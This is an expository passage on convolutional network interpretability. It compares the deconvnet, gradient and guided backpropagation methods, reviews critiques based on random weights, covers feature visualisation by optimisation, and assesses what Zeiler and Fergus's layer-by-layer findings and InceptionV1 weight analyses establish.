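*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which appeared a month after Zeiler and Fergus's paper, showed that the deconvnet computes almost the same thing as a gradient. The gradient of an activation gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation computes it by working from the activation down to the pixels. It applies the flipped filters at each convolution and sends the signal to the position of the maximum at each max pooling step. The deconvnet does the same, using its switches to locate the maximum, and differs only at the ReLU.

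Let y be the value that entered the ReLU in the forward pass and R the signal that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes R on only if y was positive, because a ReLU that was off does not react to small changes in its input. The deconvnet ignores y and passes R on only if R is positive. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two rules in guided backpropagation, which passes R on only if both y and R are positive.

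| y (forward) | R (from above) | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This small change greatly affects the pictures. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi compared eight variants of the backward pass and found that the gradient gives a fuzzy map concentrated on the object, while the deconvnet reproduces edges and outlines but spreads over more of the image. Rectifying the backward signal was necessary to recover edges. The switches mattered less, since guided backpropagation still gave a recognisable image even with every value unpooled to the centre of its window.

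The deconvnet and guided backpropagation produce clearer pictures than the gradient, but these are harder to interpret. The gradient has an exact meaning, but both methods modify it at every layer, so the result is not the derivative of anything in the network. Even an exact gradient can mislead a viewer who takes it for a picture of what the network detects. In a purely linear model, all three methods return the model's weights, some of which may cancel noise rather than detect the signal. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) cites a finding by Kindermans and colleagues that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation give incorrect explanations of linear models whose input contains noise.

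Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation because their network of 12 convolutional layers had no pooling, and therefore no switches. The deconvnet gave clear patterns for the first three layers even without an input image, but it no longer gave sharp, recognisable structure in higher layers. Their explanation is that early units tolerate little variation, so a single pattern can represent each of them, whereas no single image represents a higher unit. They then inserted 2×2 max pooling into the trained network to obtain switches and compared the methods again. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, but guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures in a network trained with pooling from the start.

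### Clear pictures from random weights

A clear projection does not necessarily show what a network has learned. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed that random networks, which have learned nothing, can also produce clear pictures of the input. They argue that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation partly recover the input image, largely regardless of the network's decision.

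Their basic case is a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, and an output unit that takes a weighted sum of all the responses. All weights are random, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Take one image patch, written as a list of numbers p. About half of the random filters respond positively to it. Averaged over all filters, the weights are zero, but the filters that respond positively to p have a slight resemblance to p. If w is a filter and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, then the average is

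E(w · [w·p > 0]) = (c / √(2π)) · p / ‖p‖

The right-hand side is the patch rescaled to a standard contrast. Positive and negative weights are equally likely in every direction other than that of p, so they cancel.

Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded positively to a patch, each multiplied by the output weight that connects it to the chosen unit. The backward ReLU sets negative output weights to zero, so the sum looks like the patch. Doing this for every patch rebuilds the image. The plain gradient uses the same filters but keeps output weights of both signs, which cancel and leave noise. The deconvnet keeps only positive output weights but includes filters whether or not they responded to the patch, so it averages over all the random filters and also gives noise.

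Adding max pooling makes the deconvnet behave like guided backpropagation. A switch sends the signal back only to the position that had the largest response in its pooling window. That response is usually positive, because the ReLU has set negative responses to zero, so the switches select almost the same filters as the forward ReLU would. The match is inexact because a window can contain several positive responses or none. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may cause the texture-like patterns typical of deconvnet pictures.

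Leon Sixt found an error in their formal proof for guided backpropagation, but their simulations agree with the prediction. With 256 random filters of 7×7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of a tabby cat from a photograph, while the deconvnet and the gradient produced noise. Adding max pooling made the deconvnet image recognisable too. In VGG-16, a much deeper network with pooling, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both restored the cat in fine detail with random weights, while the gradient still produced noise.

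The effect requires small filters, because a filter with few weights needs few random copies for the average to stabilize. On a 64×64 image, a network whose units were each connected to the whole image produced a worse picture than 64 small convolutional filters, even with 70,000 hidden units.

Nie and colleagues also tested the trained VGG-16. They projected back from the output units for different categories and found that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation each gave nearly the same picture whatever the category, while the gradient's picture changed greatly. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the average distance between the pictures for two randomly chosen categories was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. They then changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient's picture changed considerably,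 but the other two hardly changed.

Training does affect the pictures. In the trained VGG-16, guided backpropagation restored only parts of the photograph and left out much of the background. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights one layer at a time and found that the convolutional layers did this filtering, while training the fully connected layers above them made almost no difference. They attribute the filtering to trained filters covering only a small part of the space of possible patches. A first layer of edge detectors, for example, probably blocks patches without edges. The pictures then carry some information about which structure gets through the convolutional layers, but very little about the category.

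These experiments projected back from the output of the whole network. Nie and colleagues attribute the near-identical pictures in the trained network to its fully connected layers, whose units have very similar distributions of weights, but a projection from a convolutional unit does not pass through those layers. The random-weight argument, however, applies to corner units with little change. Before its own threshold, a second-layer unit is a weighted sum of rectified and pooled first-layer responses, and Nie and colleagues analyse the same kind of sum over a larger window. A random second-layer unit whose strongest patch happens to contain a corner could therefore give a picture with a corner in it. The picture would probably be a rough copy of the patch, because the number of filters needed grows with filter size, and Zeiler and Fergus's first layer has only 96 filters of 147 weights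 each.

### Swapping the unit under the same picture

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the dependence on the unit more directly. They ran a photograph through AlexNet, kept the switches and the record of which ReLUs were on, and changed only the starting point of the projection. They used three starting points: the most active unit at the centre of the image, a random unit, and a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, especially in the deeper of the two layers they tested. They conclude that the choice of unit has much less influence than the information recorded in the forward pass, so the pictures are poor direct descriptions of individual units.

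That information describes the photograph in considerable detail. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct an image from a layer's output plus the recorded information. The error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the ReLU record alone, and using both lowered it by a further 15%. The deconvnet uses only the switches and guided backpropagation uses both, so each receives much information about the photograph that did not come from the chosen unit.

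The extent of a projection is also weak evidence that a unit has selected a region of the image. Projections from a convolutional unit fade towards the sides because its receptive field is limited, and the same falloff appears with random weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi also used projections from AlexNet's output layer to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 photographs. The deconvnet labelled 75.9% of pixels correctly, compared to 79.0% for a fixed blob applied to every photograph.

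Their pictures were less sharp than those of Zeiler and Fergus, whose customised network they could not obtain. They also tested only the last pooling layer and the output layer. The pictures depended more on the choice of unit in the pooling layer than in the output layer, so the choice may well matter even more in the second layer, where the signal passes through far fewer switches. Neither they nor Nie and colleagues measured this.

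### What remains as evidence

This criticism does not affect the evidence from the photographs beside the projections. Zeiler and Fergus selected each patch because it strongly activated the unit in the forward pass, without using any backward rule. Mahendran and Vedaldi also note that the selected image already represents the unit before anyone applies the deconvnet. If nine patches from different photographs all contain a corner in the same place, this is evidence about the unit even if the projections merely copy the patches. The criticism does weaken the case for using the projection to decide which part of a patch mattered, as in the grass example.

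Zeiler and Fergus defended that step with an occlusion test. They slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the total activity of the fifth-layer channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the channel's projection showed the dog's face, and covering the face reduced the response. They concluded that the projection corresponds to the structure that stimulates the channel and that the test validates their other visualisations.

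The occlusion test doesn't use the deconvnet, so it is an independent check. It shows that the projection was in the right place for a few strong channels in three test photographs. It doesn't show whether the channel responded to details inside the region, such as the eyes or the outline, because the square covers them all at once. Zeiler and Fergus also didn't run the test on the corner units of layer 2. A second-layer response depends on at most 27×27 pixels, so covering the whole patch would almost certainly change it and would prove little. A useful version would cover one arm of the corner at a time.

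The grey square can also add four straight edges and four corners to the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists occlusion among the techniques that can give implausible explanations because they test a model on images unlike natural ones. This would be a particular problem for units that detect edges and corners.

In one photograph from the same test, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to text on a car, while the predicted category depended most on the wheel. A projection can therefore accurately show what a channel responds to without explaining the classification. Much of the criticism by Nie and colleagues concerns explanations of the classification, so it matters less for the claim that units detect corners.

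*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) partly defends such pictures. It accepts that they can stay nearly the same when the network's weights are randomised, but proposes reading them as the input information the network used, rather than as a score for how much each pixel mattered. This reading fits the finding that trained convolutional layers filter out some patches and keep others. It does not establish that a picture shows what a single unit detects, since many units can share the same information.

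### Building an image from scratch

Feature visualisation by optimisation starts from noise or a blank image instead of a reference photograph. It computes the gradient of the chosen unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that their objection does not apply here, because no selected photograph determines the initial switches and ReLU states, which then change with the image.

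Simonyan and colleagues used this method to visualise ImageNet categories. They searched for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the network's score for the category and the second term penalises pixels far from the average. Without the penalty, the method would often just raise the contrast. The corner detector, for example, gives 4b − 3 for a corner of brightness b, which grows without limit. With a small enough λ, the best image for that detector is its merged 3×3 filter divided by 2λ, so in this simple case optimisation and the deconvnet produce the same picture.

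In real networks the penalty on pixel values isn't enough. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) describe the images produced by plain optimisation as collections of "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns, and copies of motifs with no overall structure. They followed each gradient step with a small correction, such as shrinking all pixel values, blurring the image, or removing pixels with small values. More recent methods follow the same idea. *SALVE* (2025) penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly transforms the image at each step, so that a pattern remains only if it excites the target under many small changes.

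Optimised images can reveal preferences that don't appear in the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. Yosinski and colleagues examined a fifth-layer unit whose top nine images showed only dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket in another picture. The optimised images partly showed this preference for flowers, while the nine photographs and their deconvnet projections contained none. Yosinski and colleagues recommend using optimised images and live responses together. Researchers still combine methods, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) displays the 20 strongest images for each feature and also generates optimised ones.

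An optimised image shows what would excite a unit most, which may be something it never encounters. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) compares responses to optimised and real images in a model that predicts brain activity from video. An image optimised for the model's face-selective region produced a predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. The corrections that make optimised images easier to recognise also bias how the images look. If a method blurs at every step, a smooth result may reflect the blurring rather than the unit.

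Fixing some of the images' statistics can bring them closer to photographs. An image can be broken into striped gratings, each with a strength and a phase, which is the position of its stripes. The MACO method, which *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses and describes, holds the strengths constant and optimises only the phases. Phase carries most of the information about where edges lie. Mahendran and Vedaldi illustrated this by randomising the strengths in a photograph, which left its outlines recognisable.

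Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the search for a single best image with sampling from a distribution. If p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) is the activation it causes, they sample images in proportion to

p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

At β = 0 these are ordinary natural images, and a larger β favours images that excite the target more. In practice p comes from a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time, and the gradient of s guides each step. Zhou and colleagues argue that both older approaches are biased, because the top photographs from a dataset may show only a few extreme examples and optimisation finds a maximum that is not typical of natural images.

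They compared their method with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. DiffExplainer steers a diffusion model through text prompts. The features came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. All three methods reached similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced it. The new method averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95. The raters could judge whether a set suggested a clear concept, but not whether the feature detects that concept. They rated only generated images, so the study also doesn't show whether the new method's images are clearer than a set of real photographs.

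Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method's preference for natural images can hide unnatural-looking patterns that the model uses, and that the method is slower and needs more memory than optimisation. The first limitation could be serious for early layers, because the ideal stimulus for a corner detector is a bare corner, and a method that favours realistic photographs is likely to surround it with an object that isn't needed to activate the unit.

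## What Zeiler and Fergus found in each layer

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on the ImageNet 2012 training set, which contains 1.3 million photographs. The first five layers are convolutional and, after pooling, produce 256 channels of 6×6 positions, or 9,216 numbers. The next two are fully connected layers of 4,096 units each, and every unit takes all the numbers in the layer below as input. The eighth layer turns the result into a probability for each category. Training took 70 epochs (passes through the photographs) and about 12 days on one graphics card. The trained network had a top-5 error of 16.5% on the validation photographs, which is the share for which the correct category was not among the five categories the network ranked most probable.

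### From edges to whole dogs

Zeiler and Fergus published pictures of the first-layer filters without describing them. The filters look like edges and stripes of various orientations and patches of colour. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that networks trained on images all tend to learn similar first-layer features, which resemble Gabor filters or blobs of colour, almost regardless of the dataset and the training objective.

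Zeiler and Fergus describe the second layer as responding to corners and other conjunctions of edges and colours. An edge with a particular colour on one side would be one such conjunction. The receptive field is 27 pixels wide, which is enough to fit the corner of a window frame but rarely the whole window.

Zeiler and Fergus describe the third layer as having "more complex invariances" and capturing similar textures, such as mesh patterns and text. The patches that activate a text channel contain different letters in different places, so the channel can't depend on the exact position of each stroke. Mesh patterns and text both consist of many short edges in a typical arrangement, though neither is a shape in the ordinary sense.

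In the fourth layer, the patches vary more and the channels are more specific to certain categories. One channel responds to dog faces and another to birds' legs. The projections of the dog faces exaggerate the eyes and noses. Fifth-layer channels respond to entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in very different poses, though one responds to grass in the background.

Some of these patterns correspond to training labels, since ImageNet has many categories for breeds of dog, but others do not. Yosinski and colleagues watched the channels of a near-copy of AlexNet respond to live webcam video and found detectors for faces and text in its fourth and fifth layers, although neither is among the 1,000 categories. The researchers suggest that the network learns these concepts because they provide partial information useful for classification. This supports the statement that the network needs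 no special machinery or instruction for its intermediate features. Patterns also don't belong to a fixed depth, since Zeiler and Fergus gave text as an example for layer 3.

### How much the pictures can establish

Zeiler and Fergus chose the displayed channels at random, so they probably didn't publish only the clearest ones, but the descriptions are their own reading of the pictures. They name one or two examples per layer and don't count how many of the 256 second-layer channels respond to corners, or how many fit no description, though a random sample would have been a good basis for an estimate. They also set no criterion for what counts as a corner channel and asked nobody else to label the pictures. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, calls this a major limitation of visualisation in general, because interpretation typically relies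 on visual inspection by the people who developed the method. The later test with squares by Grüning and colleagues was more objective.

The nine patches per channel are also extreme cases. Each second-layer channel has 26×26 positions, so it produces about 34 million responses across 50,000 validation photographs, and the figure shows nine of the strongest. Patches that produce weaker responses can look quite different, as with the dog-face unit that also responded to flowers.

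Even a complete record of a channel's responses would not show which earlier channels it combines. For example, the hand-built corner detector fires if its four edge responses add up to more than 3. A second detector could produce the same responses without using edges. Its first layer would copy each pixel's brightness into a single channel, and its second layer would apply the merged 3×3 template to that channel, again with a bias of −3.

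If brightness ranges from 0 to 1, these two detectors give the same output on every image. Each of the four differences between neighbouring pixels is at most 1, so their sum can exceed 3 only if all four are positive. In that case the first ReLU changes nothing, and the sum of edge responses equals the template's response. In all other cases both outputs are 0. The same nine patches would therefore appear beside both detectors, although only one builds corners from edges. The first layer of a trained network detects colour blobs as well as edges, so a second-layer unit can use both.

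The deconvnet could have provided some of the missing information. The backward pass from a second-layer activation to the pixels reconstructs values for all 96 first-layer channels, and these values indicate which channels have positive weights at which positions. Zeiler and Fergus published only the final pictures, in which the contributions of all the channels overlap. In the 2014 version of the paper, they say that a general shortcoming of the method is that it shows one activation at a time and not the joint activity of a layer.

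### Tolerance and object parts

The 2013 version also contains two tests that don't depend on a person interpreting images. In the first, Zeiler and Fergus shifted, rotated and rescaled five photographs by varying amounts and measured how much each layer's output changed. Small transformations greatly affected layer 1 but had a much smaller effect on layer 7, the last layer before the output. The network's classifications were stable under shifts and rescaling but generally not under rotation, except for symmetrical objects.

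This confirms that tolerance increases between the bottom and the top of the network. But tolerance differs from complexity. A unit that responded to a single edge anywhere in the image would be extremely tolerant but no more complex than a first-layer filter. Max pooling also provides some tolerance to shifts, whatever the filters have learned.

In their second test, Zeiler and Fergus checked whether the network treats the same part of different objects alike. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye. For each photograph, they recorded which values in a layer rose and which fell. They then scored how much these rises and falls differed between photographs, so a lower score means that masking the part had a more consistent effect.

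| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Left eye | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Nose | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Random part of the dog | 0.107 | 0.073 |

In layer 5, masking an eye had a more consistent effect than masking a random part, which suggests that the layer represents eyes similarly across dogs. In layer 7 the difference nearly disappeared, perhaps, as Zeiler and Fergus propose, because the upper layers serve to distinguish breeds. The test used only five photographs. If the faces were in similar places in all of them, the eye masks were too, and this alone could have made the effect more consistent. The test supports the idea that layer 5 responds to parts of objects, but it doesn't show how layers 2 to 4 contribute to that response.

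### Which layers settled first

To follow the features during training, Zeiler and Fergus projected the strongest activation of randomly chosen channels after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 epochs. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper ones developed only after 40 to 50. That range is approximate because the published pictures show no epoch between 40 and 64. Training adjusted the weights after every 128 images, or about 10,000 times per epoch, so even the lower layers needed tens of thousands of adjustments.

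The usual explanation predicts this order, because a filter that combines edge channels can't settle while those channels are still changing. But the same is true of a filter that uses the lower channels in any other way, even if its weights follow no pattern we can describe.

The method may also exaggerate the delay. Each picture comes from whichever training photograph currently activates the channel most, and Zeiler and Fergus note that the picture changes abruptly when a different photograph takes over. In layer 2, the new photograph probably contributes a similar corner. In layer 5, it may contribute a dog in a different pose, so a small change in the weights can produce a very different picture. Measuring how much the weights changed would have avoided this problem.

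### A fault in layer 1 that appeared in layer 2

Before settling on their own design, Zeiler and Fergus visualised Krizhevsky and colleagues' network, which has 11×11 filters at stride 4 in its first layer. They found two problems. The first-layer filters were mostly very fine or very coarse patterns, with few in between. The second-layer visualisations contained aliasing artefacts, which they attributed to the large stride.

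Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to follow a pattern, so that a fine pattern looks like a coarse one. Suppose that a first-layer filter responds to vertical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. As it moves across them, its response before the ReLU rises and falls with the same period. At stride 4, the layer computes the response only at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16:

| Stride | Stripes every 5 pixels | Stripes every 20 pixels |
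|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 |
| 2 | 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 | 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81 |

At stride 4, the two rows of responses are identical, so the second layer receives a slow wave that isn't in the photograph. At stride 2, they differ. To avoid this false wave, the stripes must repeat no more than once every two strides, or every 8 pixels at stride 4 and every 4 pixels at stride 2. The very fine filters in the original first layer were probably affected most.

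Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2. The new filters were more distinctive, fewer were "dead", and the second-layer pictures no longer had visible aliasing. The top-5 error fell from 18.1% in their replication of the original network to 16.5%. They had also changed the stride of the second layer and added the missing connections in layers 3 to 5, so the improvement can't be credited to the first layer alone.

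During training, a few first-layer filters came to dominate the others, so Zeiler and Fergus also rescaled any convolutional filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1, bringing it back to that value. They call this step crucial. The orderly set of edges and colours in layer 1 is therefore partly a result of this rescaling.

The repair is stronger evidence than the pictures of the finished network, because Zeiler and Fergus changed layer 1 and saw layer 2 change as they had predicted. Layer 2 had inherited a fault from layer 1. Some of the artefacts may have come from the visualisation, since its backward pass also uses the stride and places copies of the filters 4 pixels apart. The lower error suggests that the fault was at least partly in the network itself, although the other changes could also have reduced the error.

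However, a second layer would inherit this fault whatever it did with its input. If a channel contains the same numbers for fine and coarse stripes, no filter applied only to this channel can distinguish them. The result confirms that the quality of the second layer's features depends on the first layer's output, but it doesn't show that a corner unit adds a vertical edge to a horizontal one.

### Classifying photographs from each layer

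Zeiler and Fergus also measured how useful each layer's features are for recognising objects. They kept the weights learned from ImageNet fixed and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on one layer's output to classify photographs from two other collections. A linear SVM calculates a weighted sum of its inputs for each category, with no intermediate units to form new combinations of features. Its accuracy therefore measures how directly the layer's output indicates the category.

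The collections were Caltech-101, with 9,144 photographs, and the harder Caltech-256, with 30,607. The classifier was trained on 30 photographs per category from Caltech-101 and 60 from Caltech-256. Some of the photographs also appeared in ImageNet, so Zeiler and Fergus removed them from its training set and retrained the network.

| Output of layer | Caltech-101, accuracy (%) | Caltech-256, accuracy (%) |
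|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 66.2 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 76.6 | 51.3 |
| 5 | 86.2 | 65.6 |
| 7 | 85.5 | 71.7 |

Accuracy rose with every convolutional layer on both Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. The fully connected layers added 6 percentage points on Caltech-256 but nothing on Caltech-101. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that deeper layers learn increasingly powerful features. Having more inputs can't explain the rise, because layer 1 outputs 290,400 numbers and layer 5 outputs only 9,216 after pooling.

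Accuracy rose unevenly from layer to layer. On Caltech-101, layer 2 added 21.4 points and layer 5 added 9.6, while layers 3 and 4 added 6.1 and 4.3. Caltech-256 shows the same pattern. Of these four layers, only 2 and 5 are followed by max pooling. If the classifier used the pooled outputs, some of the gain at those layers may come from tolerance to position rather than from more complex patterns.

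For comparison, Zeiler and Fergus trained the whole network from scratch on Caltech-101. It reached only 46.5%, so the features benefited from the ImageNet photographs. They did not test a network with random weights, which would have shown how much of the rise comes from the architecture. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) discusses an experiment that Jarrett and colleagues published in 2009. A single convolutional layer with random filters, followed by pooling, reached 53% on Caltech-101, and training the filters raised this only to 54.2%. The random layer scored higher than Zeiler and Fergus's trained first layer, but the networks differ too much for a direct comparison.

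Saxe and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for such results. They analyse a layer that squares one filter's responses at neighbouring positions and adds them up, which is a smoother form of pooling than taking the maximum. Among all inputs of equal overall strength, a grating at the filter's strongest frequency excites a unit in this layer most, wherever its stripes fall. The proof assumes that the filter wraps around at the image's edges and that its strongest component is not uniform brightness. Without the wraparound, the grating is still close to the best input. Since this holds for any filter, even a random one gives a unit that is selective for stripes and tolerant of shifts.

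Learning did help in Saxe and colleagues' experiments. On greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, the best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy and the best random one 53.2%. But many trained networks did worse than random ones with better filter and pooling sizes, and they recommend reporting the performance of random weights to separate the architecture's contribution from that of learning. They compared networks with a single stage of convolution and pooling, so their results don't show how much of the rise from 66.2% at layer 2 to 86.2% at layer 5 could be achieved with random weights.

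The higher layers very probably owe much of their accuracy to learning, because faces and keyboards are far more specific than gratings. But a linear classifier only measures whether the categories are easy to separate. Each layer could make them so by assembling parts into larger parts, or by mixing its inputs in a useful way that nobody could describe as an arrangement of parts.

### Removing layers

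In a further experiment, Zeiler and Fergus removed layers from their replication of the Krizhevsky network and trained each reduced version from scratch.

| Layers removed | Layers left | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 18.1 |
| 7 | 7 | 18.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 22.1 |
| 6 and 7 | 6 | 22.4 |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 4 | 50.1 |

Removing either the two middle convolutional layers or the two fully connected ones raised the error rate by about 4 percentage points, while removing all four raised it by 32. Zeiler and Fergus infer that the network needs a minimum overall depth, but that no individual section is vital. The network with all four layers removed could not fit even its training photographs. Its first guess was wrong for 71.1% of them and for 71.3% of the validation photographs.

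Because each version learned new weights, the experiment measures what a shallower network can achieve but does not directly show how the full network uses its layers. Removing layers also changes more than depth. In Zeiler and Fergus's own network, the two fully connected layers have about 54.5 million weights, compared to 3.7 million in all five convolutional layers. Without layers 3 and 4, the receptive field of the last convolutional layer would shrink from 139 pixels to 75. If the fully connected layers were missing too, the output layer would only add up responses to regions a third as wide as the image, and no unit could apply a threshold to a combination of parts more than 75 pixels apart. This may be one reason why removing all four layers hurt performance so much, but the loss of weights is another.

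Eigen, Rolfe and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Deep Architectures using a Recursive Convolutional Network*, separated the effect of depth from that of the number of weights. Fergus co-wrote the paper, which cites the layer-removal result as a motivation. Their network takes 32×32-pixel images. Its first layer has 8×8 filters and pooling, and all later layers apply 3×3 filters to a grid of constant size. In one version, the later layers share one set of filters, so adding a layer adds no weights.

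Extra layers generally still reduced the error on both CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, but the CIFAR-10 test error rose at eight shared layers. Eigen and colleagues attribute this rise mainly to overfitting, since the training error kept falling. They explain the benefit of depth by the additional nonlinearities, which let the network compute more complex functions. But each shared layer also widens the receptive field by 8 pixels, so three are enough to cover the whole image, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

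A network that shares its filters across layers could still build a hierarchy of features by reserving some channels for edges, others for corners and others for larger shapes. The shared set would then include filters that turn edges into corners and filters that turn corners into shapes, and a shape would need one more pass than a corner. Alternatively, the repeated layers could work like the sparse coding algorithms to which Eigen and colleagues compare their network. These algorithms repeat the same step to refine a description of an image in terms of a fixed set of features, so later passes would make the description more accurate without making the features more complex. Depth would reduce the error in both cases, so researchers would have to examine the weights to determine which of the two a trained network had learned.

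## What the weights show from edges to circles and boundaries

InceptionV1, the 2014 image classifier whose edge units respond to both polarities, has about 10,000 units, few enough for a group of people to try to examine them one by one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues began doing this at OpenAI, and also examined the weights between the units (*Zoom In*, 2020). They had expected something messy, but report that individual weights made sense once they knew what the units at both ends responded to.

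The group also sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers into families and worked out how selected units combine the channels below. This analysis addresses whether a corner or circle unit really adds up edges in particular places, a question that pictures of strong activations leave open.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) gives the dimensions of each layer. The fourth and fifth layers apply filters of several sizes in parallel and concatenate the resulting channels. Max pooling follows the first, third and fifth layers. The receptive fields below come from the formula given earlier. For the last two layers, the values are for the largest filters.

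| Layer | Usual name | Filter widths | Units | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | conv2d0 | 7 | 64 | 7 |
| 2 | conv2d1 | 1 | 64 | 11 |
| 3 | conv2d2 | 3 | 192 | 19 |
| 4 | mixed3a | 1, 3 and 5 | 256 | 59 |
| 5 | mixed3b | 1, 3 and 5 | 480 | 91 |

### Reading the connection between two channels

Each channel connects to each unit in the next layer through a single sheet of a filter's weights. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) displays this sheet as a small grid, like the 2×2 sheets of the hand-built corner detector. Each cell shows the weight at one position relative to the later unit. The earlier unit at that position excites the later unit if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

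The same way of reading works for channels that have nothing to do with edges. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in the fourth layer that respond where fine detail on one side meets a smoother area on the other. They often fire where a sharply focused object stands in front of a blurred background. For a unit that prefers fine detail on the left, the grids look roughly like this, with simplified numbers:

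```
from fine-texture     from coarse-texture
channels              channels
 1  0 -1              -1  0  1
 2  0 -2              -2  0  2
 1  0 -1              -1  0  1
```

The first grid is Kira's edge filter, generally known as the Sobel filter, and the article notes the resemblance. The filter detects the border of a textured region when it is applied to a channel that marks fine texture instead of to brightness. If the left column contains only fine texture and the right column only coarse texture, each grid contributes 4 and the sum is 8. If fine texture fills the whole window, the first grid gives 4 − 4 = 0 and the second also gives 0.

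All fifteen of these units get their strongest inputs from the same two groups of third-layer units, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. The units differ in the direction along which their positive and negative weights lie, which rotates with each unit's preferred orientation.

Without knowing what the earlier channels respond to, a reader can see that a grid of weights is orderly but not what it detects. In the talk slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah gives this as the reason people rarely look at weights beyond the first layer. For later layers, Olah's group labelled the units with optimised images, much as a programmer names variables.

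The labels depend partly on the weights. To decide what a unit detects, the group looked at optimised images and photographs, but also at how the unit combines earlier channels and how the next layer uses it. If a unit was called a "circle detector" partly because of its weights, the same weights can't confirm that circle detectors add up curves. The texture example is less open to this problem because the researchers also tested the units at both ends of the connection with artificial images. They showed the fourth-layer units patterns with a different frequency on each side, in all orientations, and each unit responded to a limited range of orientations. They tested the two groups of input units on uniform patterns. One group responded to fine textures and the other to coarse textures, and both mostly ignored orientation.

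### Edges that ignore polarity

In the first layer, 85% of the filters are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast filters, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article about the catalogue. Colour-contrast filters respond to one colour on one side and roughly the opposite colour on the other. Both kinds are messier than in most networks. The researchers suspect that the training signal reached the early layers poorly, since InceptionV1 predates some techniques that make deep networks easier to train. A later version trained with one of these techniques, batch normalisation, has cleaner filters.

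The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, as Shang and colleagues found in AlexNet. The second layer uses these pairs. Its filters are 1×1, so each unit has 64 weights, one per first-layer channel, and can combine channels only at the same position, not one above or beside another.

Many second-layer units put positive weights on several Gabor channels of similar orientation, including pairs of opposite sign. The effect is easiest to see with stripes that match the filter's own width. As they slide sideways, a single Gabor filter's response rises and falls like a cosine, and the ReLU removes the negative half. After a shift of half a cycle, light and dark stripes have changed places. The table gives the output of one filter, of a pair with opposite signs, and of two such pairs a quarter of a cycle apart:

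| Shift of the stripes (degrees of a cycle) | 0 | 45 | 90 | 135 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter and its negative | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Two such pairs | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

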